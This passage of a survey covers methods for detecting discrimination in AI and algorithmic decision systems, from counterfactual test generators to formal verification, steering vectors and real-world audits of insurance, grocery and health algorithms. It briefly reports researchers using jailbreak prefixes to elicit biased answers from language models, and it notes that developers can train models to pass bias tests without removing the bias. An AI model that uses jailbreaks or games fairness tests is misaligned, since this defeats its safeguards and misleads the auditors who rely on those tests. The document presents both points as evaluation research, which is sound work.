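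The limit also applies only to applicants drawn from the same distribution as the test cases. Suppose one applicant in 500 is over 80. A random sample of 3,000 files would include about six from that age group, and six tests without a flip are compatible with a flip rate of up to 39% in the group.

### Random and directed search

Galhotra and colleagues built their measure of discrimination into Themis, a tool that generates its own tests. The tester lists the program's inputs and their permitted values, and Themis does the rest:

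1. It draws a random value for every input.
2. It runs the program with each value of the protected attribute, keeping the other inputs fixed.
3. If the output changes, it counts the file as discriminatory.
4. It repeats this with new files and reports the share that were discriminatory.

Galhotra and colleagues found discrimination to be common, even in software whose designers had tried to make it fair.

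Testing combinations of attributes requires many more tests, but the measure lets testers skip some of them. If changing sex alone can flip the decision for 10% of files, then changing sex, race or both can flip it for at least 10%. A tester looking for combinations that reach 10% therefore doesn't need to test the larger set.

Random search is inefficient when discriminatory files are rare. In 2018, Udeshi and colleagues published a more directed tool, Aequitas (unrelated to the later audit toolkit of the same name). According to *Fairway* (2020), Aequitas first samples files at random, then slightly alters each discriminatory file it has found to produce more.

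The loan formula shows why this works. With one missed payment, the outcome depends on the district at any income from 56 up to just under 68. Once a search has found one such file, changing its income slightly will uncover many others.

*Machine Learning Testing* (2019), a survey, reports that Aequitas can also retrain a model to reduce the discrimination it finds. The survey also covers a method from IBM researchers that fits a simple, readable model around a given input, then solves for inputs that would take a different path through that model. Across 12 benchmarks, the method produced 3.72 times as many successful tests as Themis.

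A directed search is good for finding examples to fix, but its success rate is not a flip rate. If 70% of its tests reveal discrimination, that is partly because it searched near files where it had already found discrimination. Both kinds of search can generate impossible people, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years in the same job, unless the tester rules them out.

### Test generators for language models

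A language model has no list of inputs with permitted values, so a test generator has to write text. In *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Parziale, Catolino and colleagues (2025) use one language model to write tests for another. Their tool, CAFFE, starts from CrowS-Pairs, a collection of 1,508 sentence pairs about stereotypes. GPT-4o mini reduced each pair to a topic and two groups, such as "emotional sensitivity, gay men, straight men", and the researchers corrected the results by hand.

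The tester then chooses a purpose, such as asking a question or requesting a recommendation, and GPT-4o mini writes matched prompts about the topic. To decide how many to write, Parziale and colleagues measured how much new vocabulary each prompt added. The gains usually became negligible within about twelve prompts, so they chose twelve pairs per stereotype and purpose, or 72,384 pairs in total. CAFFE compares the tested model's two answers and fails the pair if their similarity is below a threshold, which the researchers set at 0.9 out of 1.

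On a sample of 10,858 pairs, GPT-4o mini failed 75% of the tests, Mistral 7B 89% and Llama 2 7B 93%. All three models are now obsolete, but the more serious problem is the measure of similarity. Parziale and colleagues tried three measures and chose the one that flagged the most pairs, a criterion that would rank a measure that flagged every pair as the best. Another of the three, which uses a language model called BERT to compare the answers' meanings, flagged at most about 6% of GPT-4o mini's pairs in any configuration.

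CAFFE also has no rewording baseline. Yang and colleagues criticise CrowS-Pairs and similar benchmarks for assuming that any difference within a pair comes from the group it mentions. This criticism applies even more strongly to CAFFE, because even two free-text answers to the same prompt would often differ.

Some of the prompts should get different answers. One pair asks how emotional sensitivity affects the lived experiences of gay men and of straight men, and informed answers might well differ. Parziale and colleagues acknowledge that different answers can be appropriate, and leave the final judgement to the tester. But they treat CAFFE's higher failure rates as a sign that it detects more unfairness than an earlier tool, METAL. For Llama 2's detection of toxic text, CAFFE reported failures in 94% of tests and METAL in about 32%. Without people to check which failures were real, the extra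 failures could equally be false alarms.

A later paper from the same group, *SCOPE* (Parziale, Voria and colleagues, 2026), offers a larger set of 120,640 prompt pairs, though its demonstration used only ten of them, on Gemini 2.5 Flash. All the pairs come from the same 1,508 stereotypes, with 80 pairs for each, so they amount to far fewer than 120,640 independent tests. An auditor who applied the rule of three to that number would be much too confident.

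### Comparison with worst-case search

Researchers who study adversarial robustness look for the worst case. They start from an input that the model handles correctly, such as a photograph, and search for a small change that makes the model fail. If they have access to the model's internals, they can calculate which changes increase the error fastest and follow them step by step. A model *f* is robust at the input *x* if *f*(*z*) = *f*(*x*) for every *z* within a chosen distance of *x*.

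A search for discrimination looks for two inputs that differ only in the protected attribute, and neither is given in advance. *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles* (Varshney, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) explains that this makes the problem harder, because the search can't use knowledge of one input to find the other.

A single failure also matters more in security than in fairness, because an attacker who finds it can use it repeatedly. Job applicants don't usually search for the combination of details that would make a model discriminate against them. How often the bias occurs in ordinary applications matters more to them, and one extreme example gives little information about that frequency.

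### Proving that no such pair exists

For some models, software can prove whether any two possible applicants who differ only in age would get opposite decisions. Most research on this concerns tree ensembles, which banks often use for tables of customer data. Each tree applies a few yes-or-no tests to the applicant's data and outputs a number, and the model adds up the numbers from all the trees.

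Suppose a small lender uses two trees and approves anyone whose total is above zero. The first tree gives −0.3 to applicants under 30 and +0.3 to everyone else. The second gives −0.5 to those with savings under 10,000. Among those with more savings, it gives +0.4 to car owners and +0.1 to the rest.

| Savings | Owns a car? | Total if under 30 | Total if 30 or over | Does age change the decision? |
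|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 | Either | −0.8 | −0.2 | No, both refused |
| 10,000 or more | Yes | +0.1 | +0.7 | No, both approved |
| 10,000 or more | No | −0.2 | +0.4 | Yes |

An auditor whose test files all came from car owners would find nothing. Every case in this example is easy to check, but 200 trees with up to 32 endings each have too many combinations to list. A verifier instead describes the problem as constraints: two applicants must each reach exactly one ending in every tree, they must agree on everything except age, and one total must be above zero and the other below. A solver then either finds such a pair or proves that none exists.

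*Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles* (Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues, 2025) expresses the constraints using yes-or-no variables. Varshney and colleagues combined such variables with continuous ones and handled models with up to 800 trees, each up to eight questions deep. Their definition also includes a margin *g*, so a pair counts only if the model gives one applicant a probability of at least 0.5 + *g* and the other at most 0.5 − *g*. This lets an auditor ignore flips where both probabilities are close to 0.5.

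The worst cases are very hard even when each tree tests only one feature. Varshney and colleagues prove this by turning the subset-sum problem into a question about fairness. An example of the problem is to decide whether some of the numbers 3, 5 and 9 add up to 12. The corresponding model has one yes-or-no feature for each number, and a yes adds that number to the score. A protected feature adds −12.5 or −11.5, depending on the person's group. Group membership can change the sign of the total only if the other features add up to exactly 12, as they do when the person has the features worth 3 and 9.

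Anyone who could always find a discriminatory pair quickly could therefore solve every subset-sum puzzle quickly, which nobody knows how to do. Random testing can also miss the discrimination in this construction, because with 30 such features and only one subset that reaches the target, the protected feature would matter for one combination in about a billion.

A proof covers every possible input, including people who could not exist. In the talk *Towards Trustworthy AI*, Varshney, Gupta and colleagues (2025) give an example from a diabetes model with 200 trees. Changing only the blood pressure flipped the prediction, but the patient was 81 years old and had a body mass index of 67 and 17 pregnancies. To find more useful examples, they steered the solver towards feature values that are common in the training data, and then excluded regions where the data had no records. This produced a 21-year-old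 with a body mass index of about 33, whose prediction changed when her blood pressure went from 70 to 79. The search also reproduced an oddity of the data, an insulin level of 0, which appears in the nearest real record.

One pair doesn't show how widespread a problem is, so Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026) count the affected regions of the input space in *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*. The trees' conditions divide the space into boxes within which the score never changes. In the lender's model, age, savings and car ownership each have two relevant values, which makes eight boxes. Two of them, the younger and older applicants with savings but no car, are sensitive to age. These two boxes are a quarter of the total, but they could contain far fewer than a quarter of the applicants if hardly anyone with savings lacks a car. For larger models, the researchers' tool estimates the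 count with a stated margin of error and confidence level. They tested it on models of 10 to 100 trees.

A verifier can still be useful when a model fails. *Explainable Global Fairness Verification of Tree-Based Classifiers* (2022) describes an analysis that returns a set of boxes containing every input where the protected attribute could matter, and possibly some where it doesn't. For every applicant outside those boxes, the lender has a proof that the attribute makes no difference.

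Such a guarantee is stronger than any number of tests, but it applies only to one trained model and one list of features. The lender would have to repeat the proof after retraining. Like a flip test, a proof about ethnicity would miss the district penalty in the earlier loan formula.

### Statistical certificates for language models

Existing proof methods don't work for large language models, because they need access to the model's internals and become too imprecise as models grow. *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu et al., 2025) offers a statistical guarantee instead. The auditor defines a random process for producing sets of prompts, where the prompts in each set differ only in the group they mention, then draws a sample of sets and runs the model on them. A separate program judges whether the answers in each set show bias. The certificate is a confidence interval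 for the share of all such sets that would get unbiased answers.

For example, if all 50 sampled sets pass, the 95% interval runs from about 93% to 100%. If 45 pass, it runs from about 78% to 97%. The method only requires sending prompts, so it also works on commercial models.

In their experiments, Chaudhary and colleagues put random prefixes in front of a fixed set of questions. Some prefixes were meaningless strings, and others were mixtures of known jailbreaks, which are texts designed to get around a model's safety training. The jailbreak mixtures easily brought out biased answers from leading models of the time, and larger models were not consistently fairer.

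Such a certificate covers only questions from the chosen process, so an auditor who certifies a model on meaningless prefixes learns little about how it handles résumés. The certificate also depends on the program that detects bias. The two similarity measures from the CAFFE study would have produced very different certificates from the same answers, even with correctly calculated intervals.

### Steering a model from the inside

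All of these methods change the model's input, which for a language model means changing words. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) instead change how the model represents gender or race internally. As a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers have found that many concepts correspond roughly to a direction in the space of these lists, and moving along that direction strengthens or weakens the concept. A steering vector specifies one such direction and how far to move along it.

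To find the vector for gender, Cyberey and colleagues used sentences that ChatGPT had written to reflect gender stereotypes. For race, they used sentences in African American English and in the standard English common among white Americans. The extraction has four steps:

1. For each sentence, compare the probabilities that the model gives to the two concepts, such as female and male. The difference is the sentence's score.
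2. Subtract the average activations of neutral sentences, which the model associates with neither concept.
3. Average what remains on each side, giving more weight to sentences with stronger scores. The difference between the two averages is the direction.
4. Use a separate set of sentences to pick the best layer and to set the vector's length, so that a push between −1 and +1 covers the model's normal range of scores.

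The audit then removes any explicit mention of gender or race from the test prompt and changes the activations *h* at the chosen layer to

*h*′ = *h* − *ρv̂* + *λv*.

Here *v* is the steering vector, and *v̂* is the same vector scaled to length 1. *ρ* measures how far the prompt already leans towards one concept, so subtracting *ρv̂* moves it to a neutral point. The last term pushes it towards one side or the other by *λ*. Cyberey and colleagues ran every prompt with *λ* from −1 to +1 in steps of 0.2 and fitted a straight line to the outputs. The slope of the line is the model's sensitivity. If the conviction rate rises from 50% at *λ* = −1 to 60% at 0 and 70% at +1, the slope is 10 percentage points per unit of *λ*.

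They tried this on four simulated tasks: criminal trials, credit scoring, college admissions and medical exam questions. The models were small, with public weights, and have all since been superseded. Some were specialised for law, finance or medicine. In admissions and medicine, both steering and ordinary text edits mostly showed gaps below one point, which suggests that steering doesn't find bias everywhere.

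The trial task followed the design of Hofmann and colleagues' dialect study. For Saul-7B, a model trained on legal documents, switching the defendant's dialect changed the conviction rate by only 2.5 to 3 points. Steering gave a slope of about 20, with more convictions towards the "Black" end. Cyberey and colleagues conclude that text-based tests can miss a model's dependence on race.

### Whether the internal effect is a real risk

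Cyberey and colleagues also repeated the trial test with race stated outright in the prompt, and with a second steering vector that they extracted from texts people wrote about their own or an assumed racial identity. The table gives the effect on conviction rates in percentage points. Positive numbers mean more convictions for Black defendants.

| Model | Text: dialect | Text: race stated | Steering: dialect vector | Steering: identity vector |
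|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.4 | −14.4 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Ministral 8B | −0.3 | −7.8 | 6.6 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.9 | −6.4 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Saul-7B | 2.9 | −14.7 | 19.7 | 4.6 |

The slope for Saul-7B falls from 19.7 to 4.6 with the second vector. Cyberey and colleagues attribute the drop to the two vectors coming from different layers and having different scales. That is plausible, but it means the slope depends heavily on how the auditor sets up the test. The slope is also in different units from the results of the text edits. The paper defines it as the change per unit of *λ*, and the two ends of the scale are two units apart, so a slope of 20 would mean a difference of about 40 points between the ends. The dialect test instead subtracts one group's average from the other's.

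For the other three models, the two vectors agree well, but the two kinds of text edit give very different results. Cyberey and colleagues take this as evidence that steering is more reliable. The agreement shows that the vectors measure much the same thing, but not that this thing determines how the models treat real defendants. All four models convicted less often with prompts that identified the speaker as Black, the opposite of what steering would suggest. For a court system that records defendants' race in its files, the text test would be the better guide.

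One possible explanation is that training has taught the models to be careful when a prompt mentions race, and that steering bypasses this caution. If so, the internal effect might also appear when prompts contain subtler cues. Cyberey and colleagues tested something similar for gender in credit scoring. They removed explicit gender from 1,000 loan profiles and added first names, ranked by the percentage of American babies given each name who were girls. In all four models, more feminine names led to fewer predictions of bad credit, the same direction of effect as with steering.

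The best evidence for their method is that steering correctly predicted the direction of the names' effect in the finance model, where stating the gender had pointed the other way. The evidence on the size of the effect is less convincing. In Llama 3.1, stating the gender changed the predicted rate of bad credit by 0.7 points, and steering gave a slope of 5.1. Names given only to girls or only to boys produced a gap of 4.3 points, but the gap fell to 1.3 when the researchers included all names given at least 90% of the time to one sex. Names that belong exclusively to one sex may also be unusual in other ways, such as their ethnic associations. With most applicants' names, the gap would be much closer to the 0.7 points found by stating the gender.

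Steering can also push a model into a state that no real prompt would produce. Cyberey and colleagues set the length of the vector using sentences full of gender stereotypes or dialect, and they acknowledge that these may not represent the inputs in a real audit. A loan file contains much weaker signals. An auditor could measure where real files fall along the direction and calculate the slope only over that range. If real files lie between −0.1 and +0.1 and the relationship is linear, a slope of 20 implies a difference of about 4 points between the extremes.

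The vector may also represent more than one concept. A direction extracted from dialect probably includes informality and perhaps social class, and sentences about gender stereotypes also describe occupations and personalities. Cyberey and colleagues checked for side effects with Sobol indices, the shares of variance introduced earlier. In the credit task, steering changed the influence of the five most important other variables, such as credit history, by at most 0.01, while adding names to the prompts changed it by up to 0.07. The result is reassuring about those variables, but the check can't detect concepts that aren't in the loan file, such as informality. Pushing the model equally far in random directions would be a useful control, serving the same purpose as a rewording baseline.

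Steering requires access to the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Outside auditors can't see the weights of most commercial models, so the developer would have to run the test or give them access. Cyberey and colleagues argue that access is worth demanding because developers can train a model to pass familiar text tests without removing the underlying bias.

### Editing the internal signal

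The same technique can reduce bias as well as measure it. In the hiring experiments where company details had brought back racial gaps, Karvonen and Marks also edited the internal signals for race and gender in four open models. They ran the models on Tamkin and colleagues' decision scenarios and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between two groups' averages, adjusted for how much each number normally varies, gave a direction *u*. They also calculated the midpoint *b* between the two groups along it. While the model read a résumé, they replaced its activations *v* at every word and in every layer with

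*v*′ = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u*,

where *v*·*u* is the position of the activations along *u*. Whatever the candidate's name suggested, the model then continued from the midpoint between the groups.

The remaining gaps in interview rates were typically below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5, compared with up to 12 before the edit. The edit reduced general ability only slightly. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 to 0.5 points for two of the models and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the two versions of Gemma 3. In tests where the models had not been biased, the share of candidates they accepted changed by at most 1.8 points. Setting the signal to its midpoint was important, because setting it to zero left Gemma 3 unable to give valid answers.

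Karvonen and Marks cite less successful earlier work by Nguyen and Tan (2025), who removed racial information from two smaller models and cut bias by about half, but found that the fix generalized poorly to other prompts. Karvonen and Marks derived their directions from short invented scenarios, and these still worked on real résumés, including those where a college was the only clue to the candidate's race.

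These results give more direct support than steering does to the idea that internal signals for race can affect real decisions. The gaps appeared with ordinary résumés and shrank when the researchers moved the signal towards neutral rather than pushing it to an extreme. However, the edit covers only the contrasts between Black and White and between male and female, so a model could still respond to age or disability.

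A hospital would also have to be more careful than an employer, because sex is irrelevant to most hiring decisions but matters for some diagnoses. A model that treats every patient as halfway between male and female could miss those diagnoses. The hospital would need to run dependence tests on the patient's sex after the edit.

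## Evidence from systems in use

Most of the experiments so far tested a model by itself, on files or prompts that researchers had prepared. In a live service, the model is part of a larger system that includes customer records, business rules and often an employee who makes the final decision. Researchers can study such a system by sending it matched requests from outside or by comparing outcomes for real people in different groups. They have done both with British car insurance, and the results seem at first to contradict each other.

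### Car insurance quotes by postcode

In the summer of 2021, the charity Citizens Advice had consultants collect car insurance quotes for six invented drivers at eight English postcodes. The consultants carried out 649 checks and kept most details the same, including the car, the job and the claims history, according to The Independent's *Motorists paying ‘ethnicity penalty’ for car insurance, says Citizens Advice*. Changing the driver's name made no statistically significant difference to the price. But in postcodes where more than half the residents came from ethnic minorities, quotes were at least £280 a year higher than in mostly white ones.

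Insurers replied that they never use ethnicity. LBC, under the same headline, quoted their trade association as saying that two people of different ethnicities in the same postcode pay the same premium, all else being equal. Citizens Advice agrees, saying in its press release on Wired-Gov that everyone in the postcode pays the higher price. So both sides describe a system that passes an invariance test on names and responds to postcode, much like the loan formula with its deduction for district A.

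Whether postcode is a fair measure of risk is disputed. Citizens Advice checked crime, deprivation, road accidents and population density, and concluded that these could not explain the difference in insurance prices between areas. But it is hard to separate an area's ethnic mix from other differences between places with only eight postcodes. BBC Verify later collected thousands of quotes for identical drivers at different addresses. Zafar reports in *Exploring the ethnicity penalty in insurance* that prices were a third higher in some of the areas with the largest minority populations.

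Citizens Advice also had data on what people paid. In *Discriminatory Pricing*, Hann, Lynn and colleagues analysed the budgets of about 15,000 people who sought debt help from the charity in 2022. After adjusting for age, gender and income, they estimated that people of colour paid £864 a year for car insurance and white people £616. They did not adjust for where clients lived or their past insurance claims, and people in debt may not be typical drivers.

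In December 2025 the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British insurers, published a much larger comparison. *Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales*, by Barakov, Barrett and colleagues, used 6.1 million policies from insurers with more than half the market. The policies did not record ethnicity, so the researchers used the share of minority residents in each driver's neighbourhood, an area of 1,000 to 3,000 people. Premiums and insurers' expected claims costs both rose with that share. The last column of the table shows how much of the average premium remained unexplained after the researchers adjusted for expected claims, the driver's age, the type of policy and some features of the area.

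| Area | Minority residents | Average premium | Unexplained difference from an all-white area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipswich | 6% | £356 | £4 |
| Bradford | 21% | £543 | £13 |
| Brixton | 35% | £635 | £22 |
| Luton | 43% | £627 | £28 |

Before the adjustment, the difference for Luton was almost £300.

The small remainder is reassuring only if the insurers predicted claims accurately. If they overestimated claims in minority areas, adjusting for expected claims would hide the overcharge. Barakov and colleagues compared expected claims with actual ones. The average difference was roughly constant across areas, except in the tenth of areas with the most minority residents, where it was slightly larger. But actual claims were missing or zero for 53% of policies, so this is a rough check. The researchers also had no access to the insurers' full algorithms, and they call their analysis descriptive,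 not causal.

The £280 and £28 figures can both be right. The first is the effect of changing a driver's address, and the second is what remains after allowing for the higher claims insurers expect there. Insurers can charge the same driver much more in Luton while still pricing roughly in line with risk. Neither figure shows whether it is fair for a careful driver to pay for the risks of a neighbourhood.

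### The same groceries at different prices

Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes five tests of Instacart, an American grocery delivery platform, in September 2025. The think tank, Consumer Reports and More Perfect Union recruited volunteers, who in each test filled the same basket of 18 to 20 items from the same store at the same time and sent in screenshots of the prices. In one test they sat together in a conference room, which ruled out differences in location.

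About 74% of the items had more than one price. A basket from a Safeway store in Seattle cost some shoppers $114.34 and others $119.85 or $123.93. On average, basket totals varied by about 7%.

The researchers then checked whether prices differed by shoppers' age, race, gender, income or previous use of Instacart, and found no significant differences. This fits Instacart's statement that it assigned shoppers to price groups at random and used no personal data in these experiments. The price variation resembles the randomness in a language model's output, except that Instacart created it on purpose. A tester who compared one man's basket with one woman's could easily have found a gap of several dollars and mistakenly attributed it to sex.

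Only 193 of the 437 participants sent in usable data, so the study could have missed small demographic effects. If basket totals vary with a standard deviation of 2.5%, the usual formula for the smallest detectable difference implies that a comparison of two equal halves of the sample would probably detect a gap of 1% or more. For a group that makes up a tenth of the sample, the gap would have to be about 1.7%. The result is therefore good evidence against large price differences between groups, at least among these volunteers, but not against small ones.

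Nobody can repeat the test. Fortune (2025) reported on 22 December that Instacart was ending the programme.

### Obstacles to testing from outside

A matched test of a live service usually needs many requests, some of which must contain false details. Services often forbid both in their terms of use. Researchers can recruit real customers to avoid inventing accounts, but this is slow, and some of Groundwork Collaborative's volunteers dropped out because they did not want to open an Instacart account.

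Real accounts also have a history, which the service may use to personalise its response. A tester can ask people about their past purchases but cannot make those purchases identical. New accounts have no history, but they show only how the service treats new customers. According to Instacart's website, retailers can target offers specifically to new or existing customers.

Companies also change their systems without notice. If a tester collects one group's quotes on Monday and another's on Tuesday, an overnight price update will look like discrimination. Sending both versions at the same time, as the grocery study did, avoids this. Alternating the order of requests also helps.

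The hardest problem for outside testers is that they do not know what other information the system uses. An insurer that looks up a driver's record will find nothing for an invented person, and may quote a price that no real customer would get. OpenAI avoided this when it replayed real chats under different names, because it controlled the system and had the original requests. Outsiders cannot do the same unless the company or the law gives them access.

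### A health algorithm that did not use race

In the best-known case of bias in a health algorithm, a tester who only changed patients' race would have missed the bias, even with perfect access. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as more attention from nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, programs of this kind scored about 200 million people a year.

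The program took a year of a patient's insurance records and produced a risk score. At the hospital in the study, patients in the top 3% qualified for the extra care automatically. The hospital referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who decided whether to enrol them. Race was not an input, so changing a patient's recorded race could not have changed the score.

The researchers had the scores, inputs and later medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. At the score where patients qualified automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the White patients' average of 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, anaemia and kidney failure than White patients with the same score.

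This happened because the developers had trained the program to predict costs, although it was supposed to find the patients with the greatest health needs. Costs can seem a reasonable substitute for health needs because sick people usually cost more. But Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues link this difference to poorer access to care, less trust in the health system and discrimination. A program that predicted costs accurately would therefore underestimate how ill Black patients were.

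Whether a group outcome test reveals this problem depends on the outcome. Three comparisons of the same patients point to three different conclusions.

| Comparison | Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies automatically | Black patients were 17.7% of those who qualified and 11.9% of the sample | The program favours Black patients |
| Costs at the same score | Almost equal | The program is unbiased |
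| Illness at the same score | Black patients were sicker | The program is biased against Black patients |

Only the third comparison measures what the extra care was meant to address. To estimate the size of the bias, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of those who qualified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

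The researchers also trained new models on the same kind of data, again without race. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group in the model that predicted total costs and 26.7% in the model that predicted the number of active chronic conditions. Both models would have had a flip rate of zero on race, yet the second selected almost twice as many Black patients as the first.

The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a combination of health and costs, which greatly reduced the bias.

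### When a gap between groups misleads

Groups can differ in ways that matter to a decision, so a difference in outcomes does not always mean that a system is unfair. In a 2020 article that Stoyanovich and Wood reprint in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, Kusner and Loftus give the example of arrests for violent crime. Men commit more violent crimes than women, so equal arrest rates would not be a sensible test of fairness.

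One remedy is to compare people who are alike in the relevant respects, but someone has to choose those respects. In the health case, comparing patients with the same expected costs hid the bias. In the insurance case, comparing drivers with the same expected claims also removed most of the gap. The adjustment is easier to defend for insurance, because premiums are meant to cover claims, whereas the health program was meant to find sick people rather than expensive ones.

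Even a relevant measure can reflect earlier unfairness. Kusner and Loftus point out that a disabled person may be less able to repay a loan because employers discriminate. A lender that approves the same share of disabled and non-disabled people among those who would repay passes a common outcome test, but the test doesn't correct for the effect of that discrimination on who can repay.

### Monitoring each prediction

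Outcome tests take time. The hospital, for example, had to wait a year to see how ill its patients were. *Prediction Sensitivity* (Maughan, Ngong and Near, 2022) proposes a measure that a company could calculate for every prediction as it happens and use as a warning. It estimates how strongly the prediction depends on features that reveal a person's group, without needing to know which group the person belongs to.

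The company first trains a second model, *A*, to guess the protected attribute from the other information in a file. For a person with features *x*, the prediction sensitivity of the main model *F* is

PS(*x*) = |∇*A*(*x*)| · |∇*F*(*x*)|.

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, a list of how fast a model's output changes as each feature changes slightly. The formula multiplies each feature's influence on the guess about the person's group by its influence on the prediction, ignoring plus and minus signs, and adds up the results.

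In the loan example, suppose that the two ethnic groups are equally large. Income and missed payments say nothing about an applicant's ethnicity, but living in district A raises the chance of belonging to the first group from 20% to 80%, or by 0.6. Treating the district as a number from 0 to 1, the sensitivity is

0 × 0.5 + 0 × 8 + 0.6 × 6 = 3.6,

the same as the gap between the group averages. An ordinary flip of ethnicity would have given zero.

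Maughan and colleagues suggest recording the average sensitivity before the system goes into use and raising an alarm when a new prediction's sensitivity is far above that average. An expert could then make the decision instead. They tested the idea on invented data and two standard datasets, one about income and one about reoffending, but not on a working service.

With fully trained models, the warning's average score on the real datasets was between 67% and 76%. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen problem case gets a higher sensitivity than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing would score 50%. A detector in this range might catch 60% of problem cases and wrongly flag 25% of the others. If 500 of 10,000 decisions are problem cases, it would raise 300 correct alarms and 2,375 false ones. Few companies could have an expert review 2,675 files to find 300 real problems.

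The researchers also could not know for certain which predictions were unfair. They trained a second classifier on data in which every person appeared twice, once with each value of the protected attribute, and counted a prediction as unfair if the two classifiers disagreed. As they acknowledge, this leaves proxies for the protected attribute unchanged, so some of the apparent mistakes may be due to flaws in this comparison.

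The formula can also produce false alarms, because a feature can be associated with a group without being caused by membership of it. It ignores plus and minus signs, so it adds up two effects that cancel out for the group. Maughan and colleagues argue that it will not miss real problems if *A* captures the relevant correlations, but that condition can easily fail. If the file states a person's sex, *A* can use it directly and give little weight to the proxies, so the formula may miss discrimination through them.

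Gradients also describe only small changes. A tree ensemble's score moves in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, even where moving an input past the next step would change the decision. Calculating gradients also requires access to the model's internals, so journalists and other outsiders cannot use the method.

### People who follow the model's advice

In many organisations, a model only makes recommendations. A biased model might do little harm if the people who receive its recommendations corrected its biases. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), a University of Washington study, tested this with 528 Americans recruited online.

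Each participant read five résumés for a job and chose three candidates to interview. Two qualified candidates were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the version of the experiment. The fifth was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any trial in which a participant chose him. In every remaining trial, the participant therefore chose two candidates from one group and one from the other. Participants had four minutes per job and, in three of their four trials, saw recommendations that they believed came from an AI system but that the researchers had set in advance.

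Participants showed no significant preference for either group without recommendations or with balanced ones. When the system recommended only White candidates for high-status jobs such as nurse practitioner, participants favoured White candidates about 90% of the time. When it recommended only the non-White candidates, participants favoured White candidates 9% of the time. When the system had a more moderate bias, modelled on real screening software, it favoured White candidates for these jobs about 74% of the time, and participants did so 75% of the time.

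Some participants who called the recommendations poor or unimportant still shifted their choices towards them. Taking a test of unconscious racial associations before reading the résumés seemed to reduce stereotyped choices by about 13%, but none of the direct comparisons was statistically significant.

Professional recruiters would probably follow bad advice less often than the participants in this experiment did. The participants were in a hurry and had no job at stake, and the four serious candidates were about equally good, so following the recommendation didn't mean choosing a clearly worse one. The experiment shows that a human check is weak protection in close cases, where a recommendation is most likely to decide who is chosen, but not that people would choose a White candidate over a clearly better Black one.

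The hospital's records suggest that experienced professionals don't reliably correct a model either. Of the patients who joined the extra-care programme, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had picked patients at random from those with similar scores, the share would have been 18.3%. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that the doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but the difference between these figures could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients predicted to have the most chronic conditions at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%.

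A test of the model alone misses what recruiters do with its recommendations, so it can overstate or understate the gap in interviews. Suppose a model recommends 60% of White applicants and 50% of equally qualified Black applicants, and recruiters interview 90% of those it recommends and 10% of the rest. The gap in interviews is then 8 points, compared with 10 in the model's recommendations. If recruiters instead interview 20% of the White applicants the model rejected but still only 10% of the Black ones, the gap grows to 12 points. Those recruiters would produce a gap of 5 points even if the model recommended 50% of each group.

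### What matched tests and outcome data can detect

| Problem | Matched test | Outcome data |
|---|---|---|
| The system responds to a name or a stated group | Detects it if the test includes that cue | May miss it if other differences offset it |
| A proxy such as a postcode raises the price | Detects it only if the tester changes the proxy | Shows a gap but not its cause |
| The model predicts the wrong thing, such as cost instead of need | Misses it if the tester changes only the group | Detects it if there is a separate measure of need |
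| The system favours a group in some cases and penalises it in others | Detects it with enough repeated cases | Misses it if the effects cancel out |
| Groups differ in relevant ways | Holds these differences fixed | Can mistake them for bias |
| Staff follow or override the model | Misses it if the tester has access only to the model | Includes it if the records show final decisions |

The two methods can also be used together. In the insurance dispute, a regulator with access to the pricing systems could take real customers' files, change only the postcode and record the new prices. It could then compare each price difference with the difference in claims costs between similar drivers in the two areas. If changing a driver's postcode to one in a minority area added £280 to the price, but similar drivers there cost only £100 more in claims, the insurer would have to explain the other £180.

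## What the test can support in law and in an assurance case

A regulator, customer or judge usually wants to know whether a system is fair enough to use or whether it breaks the law. A matched-pair test shows only whether editing a detail, such as a name, changed a decision, so someone has to argue from that result to a conclusion about fairness or legality.

### Building an assurance case

Engineers in aviation and manufacturing have written such arguments for decades in documents called assurance cases. The Alan Turing Institute's *Pouring Your First Cup of TEA*, an introduction to its platform for writing them, describes their parts. A goal claim states what the team wants to show. Property claims break the goal into smaller statements, evidence supports those statements, and notes on context limit where the argument applies. An AI system for hospital staff needs different claims and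 evidence from one that patients use at home.

Burr and Leslie (2021), in *Ethical Assurance*, warn that "this decision support tool is fair" is too vague to serve as a goal, because readers will ask which notion of fairness the team means. They recommend naming the system, its users and the setting. The claim "this screening tool does not disadvantage applicants because of sex" has the same problem. It could mean that the tool ignores an applicant's stated sex, or that equally able women and men have the same chance of an interview. An employer who means both needs at least these sub-claims:

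| Sub-claim | Main evidence | What a matched-pair test adds |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the name, title and pronouns does not change the recommendation | Matched pairs | Direct support |
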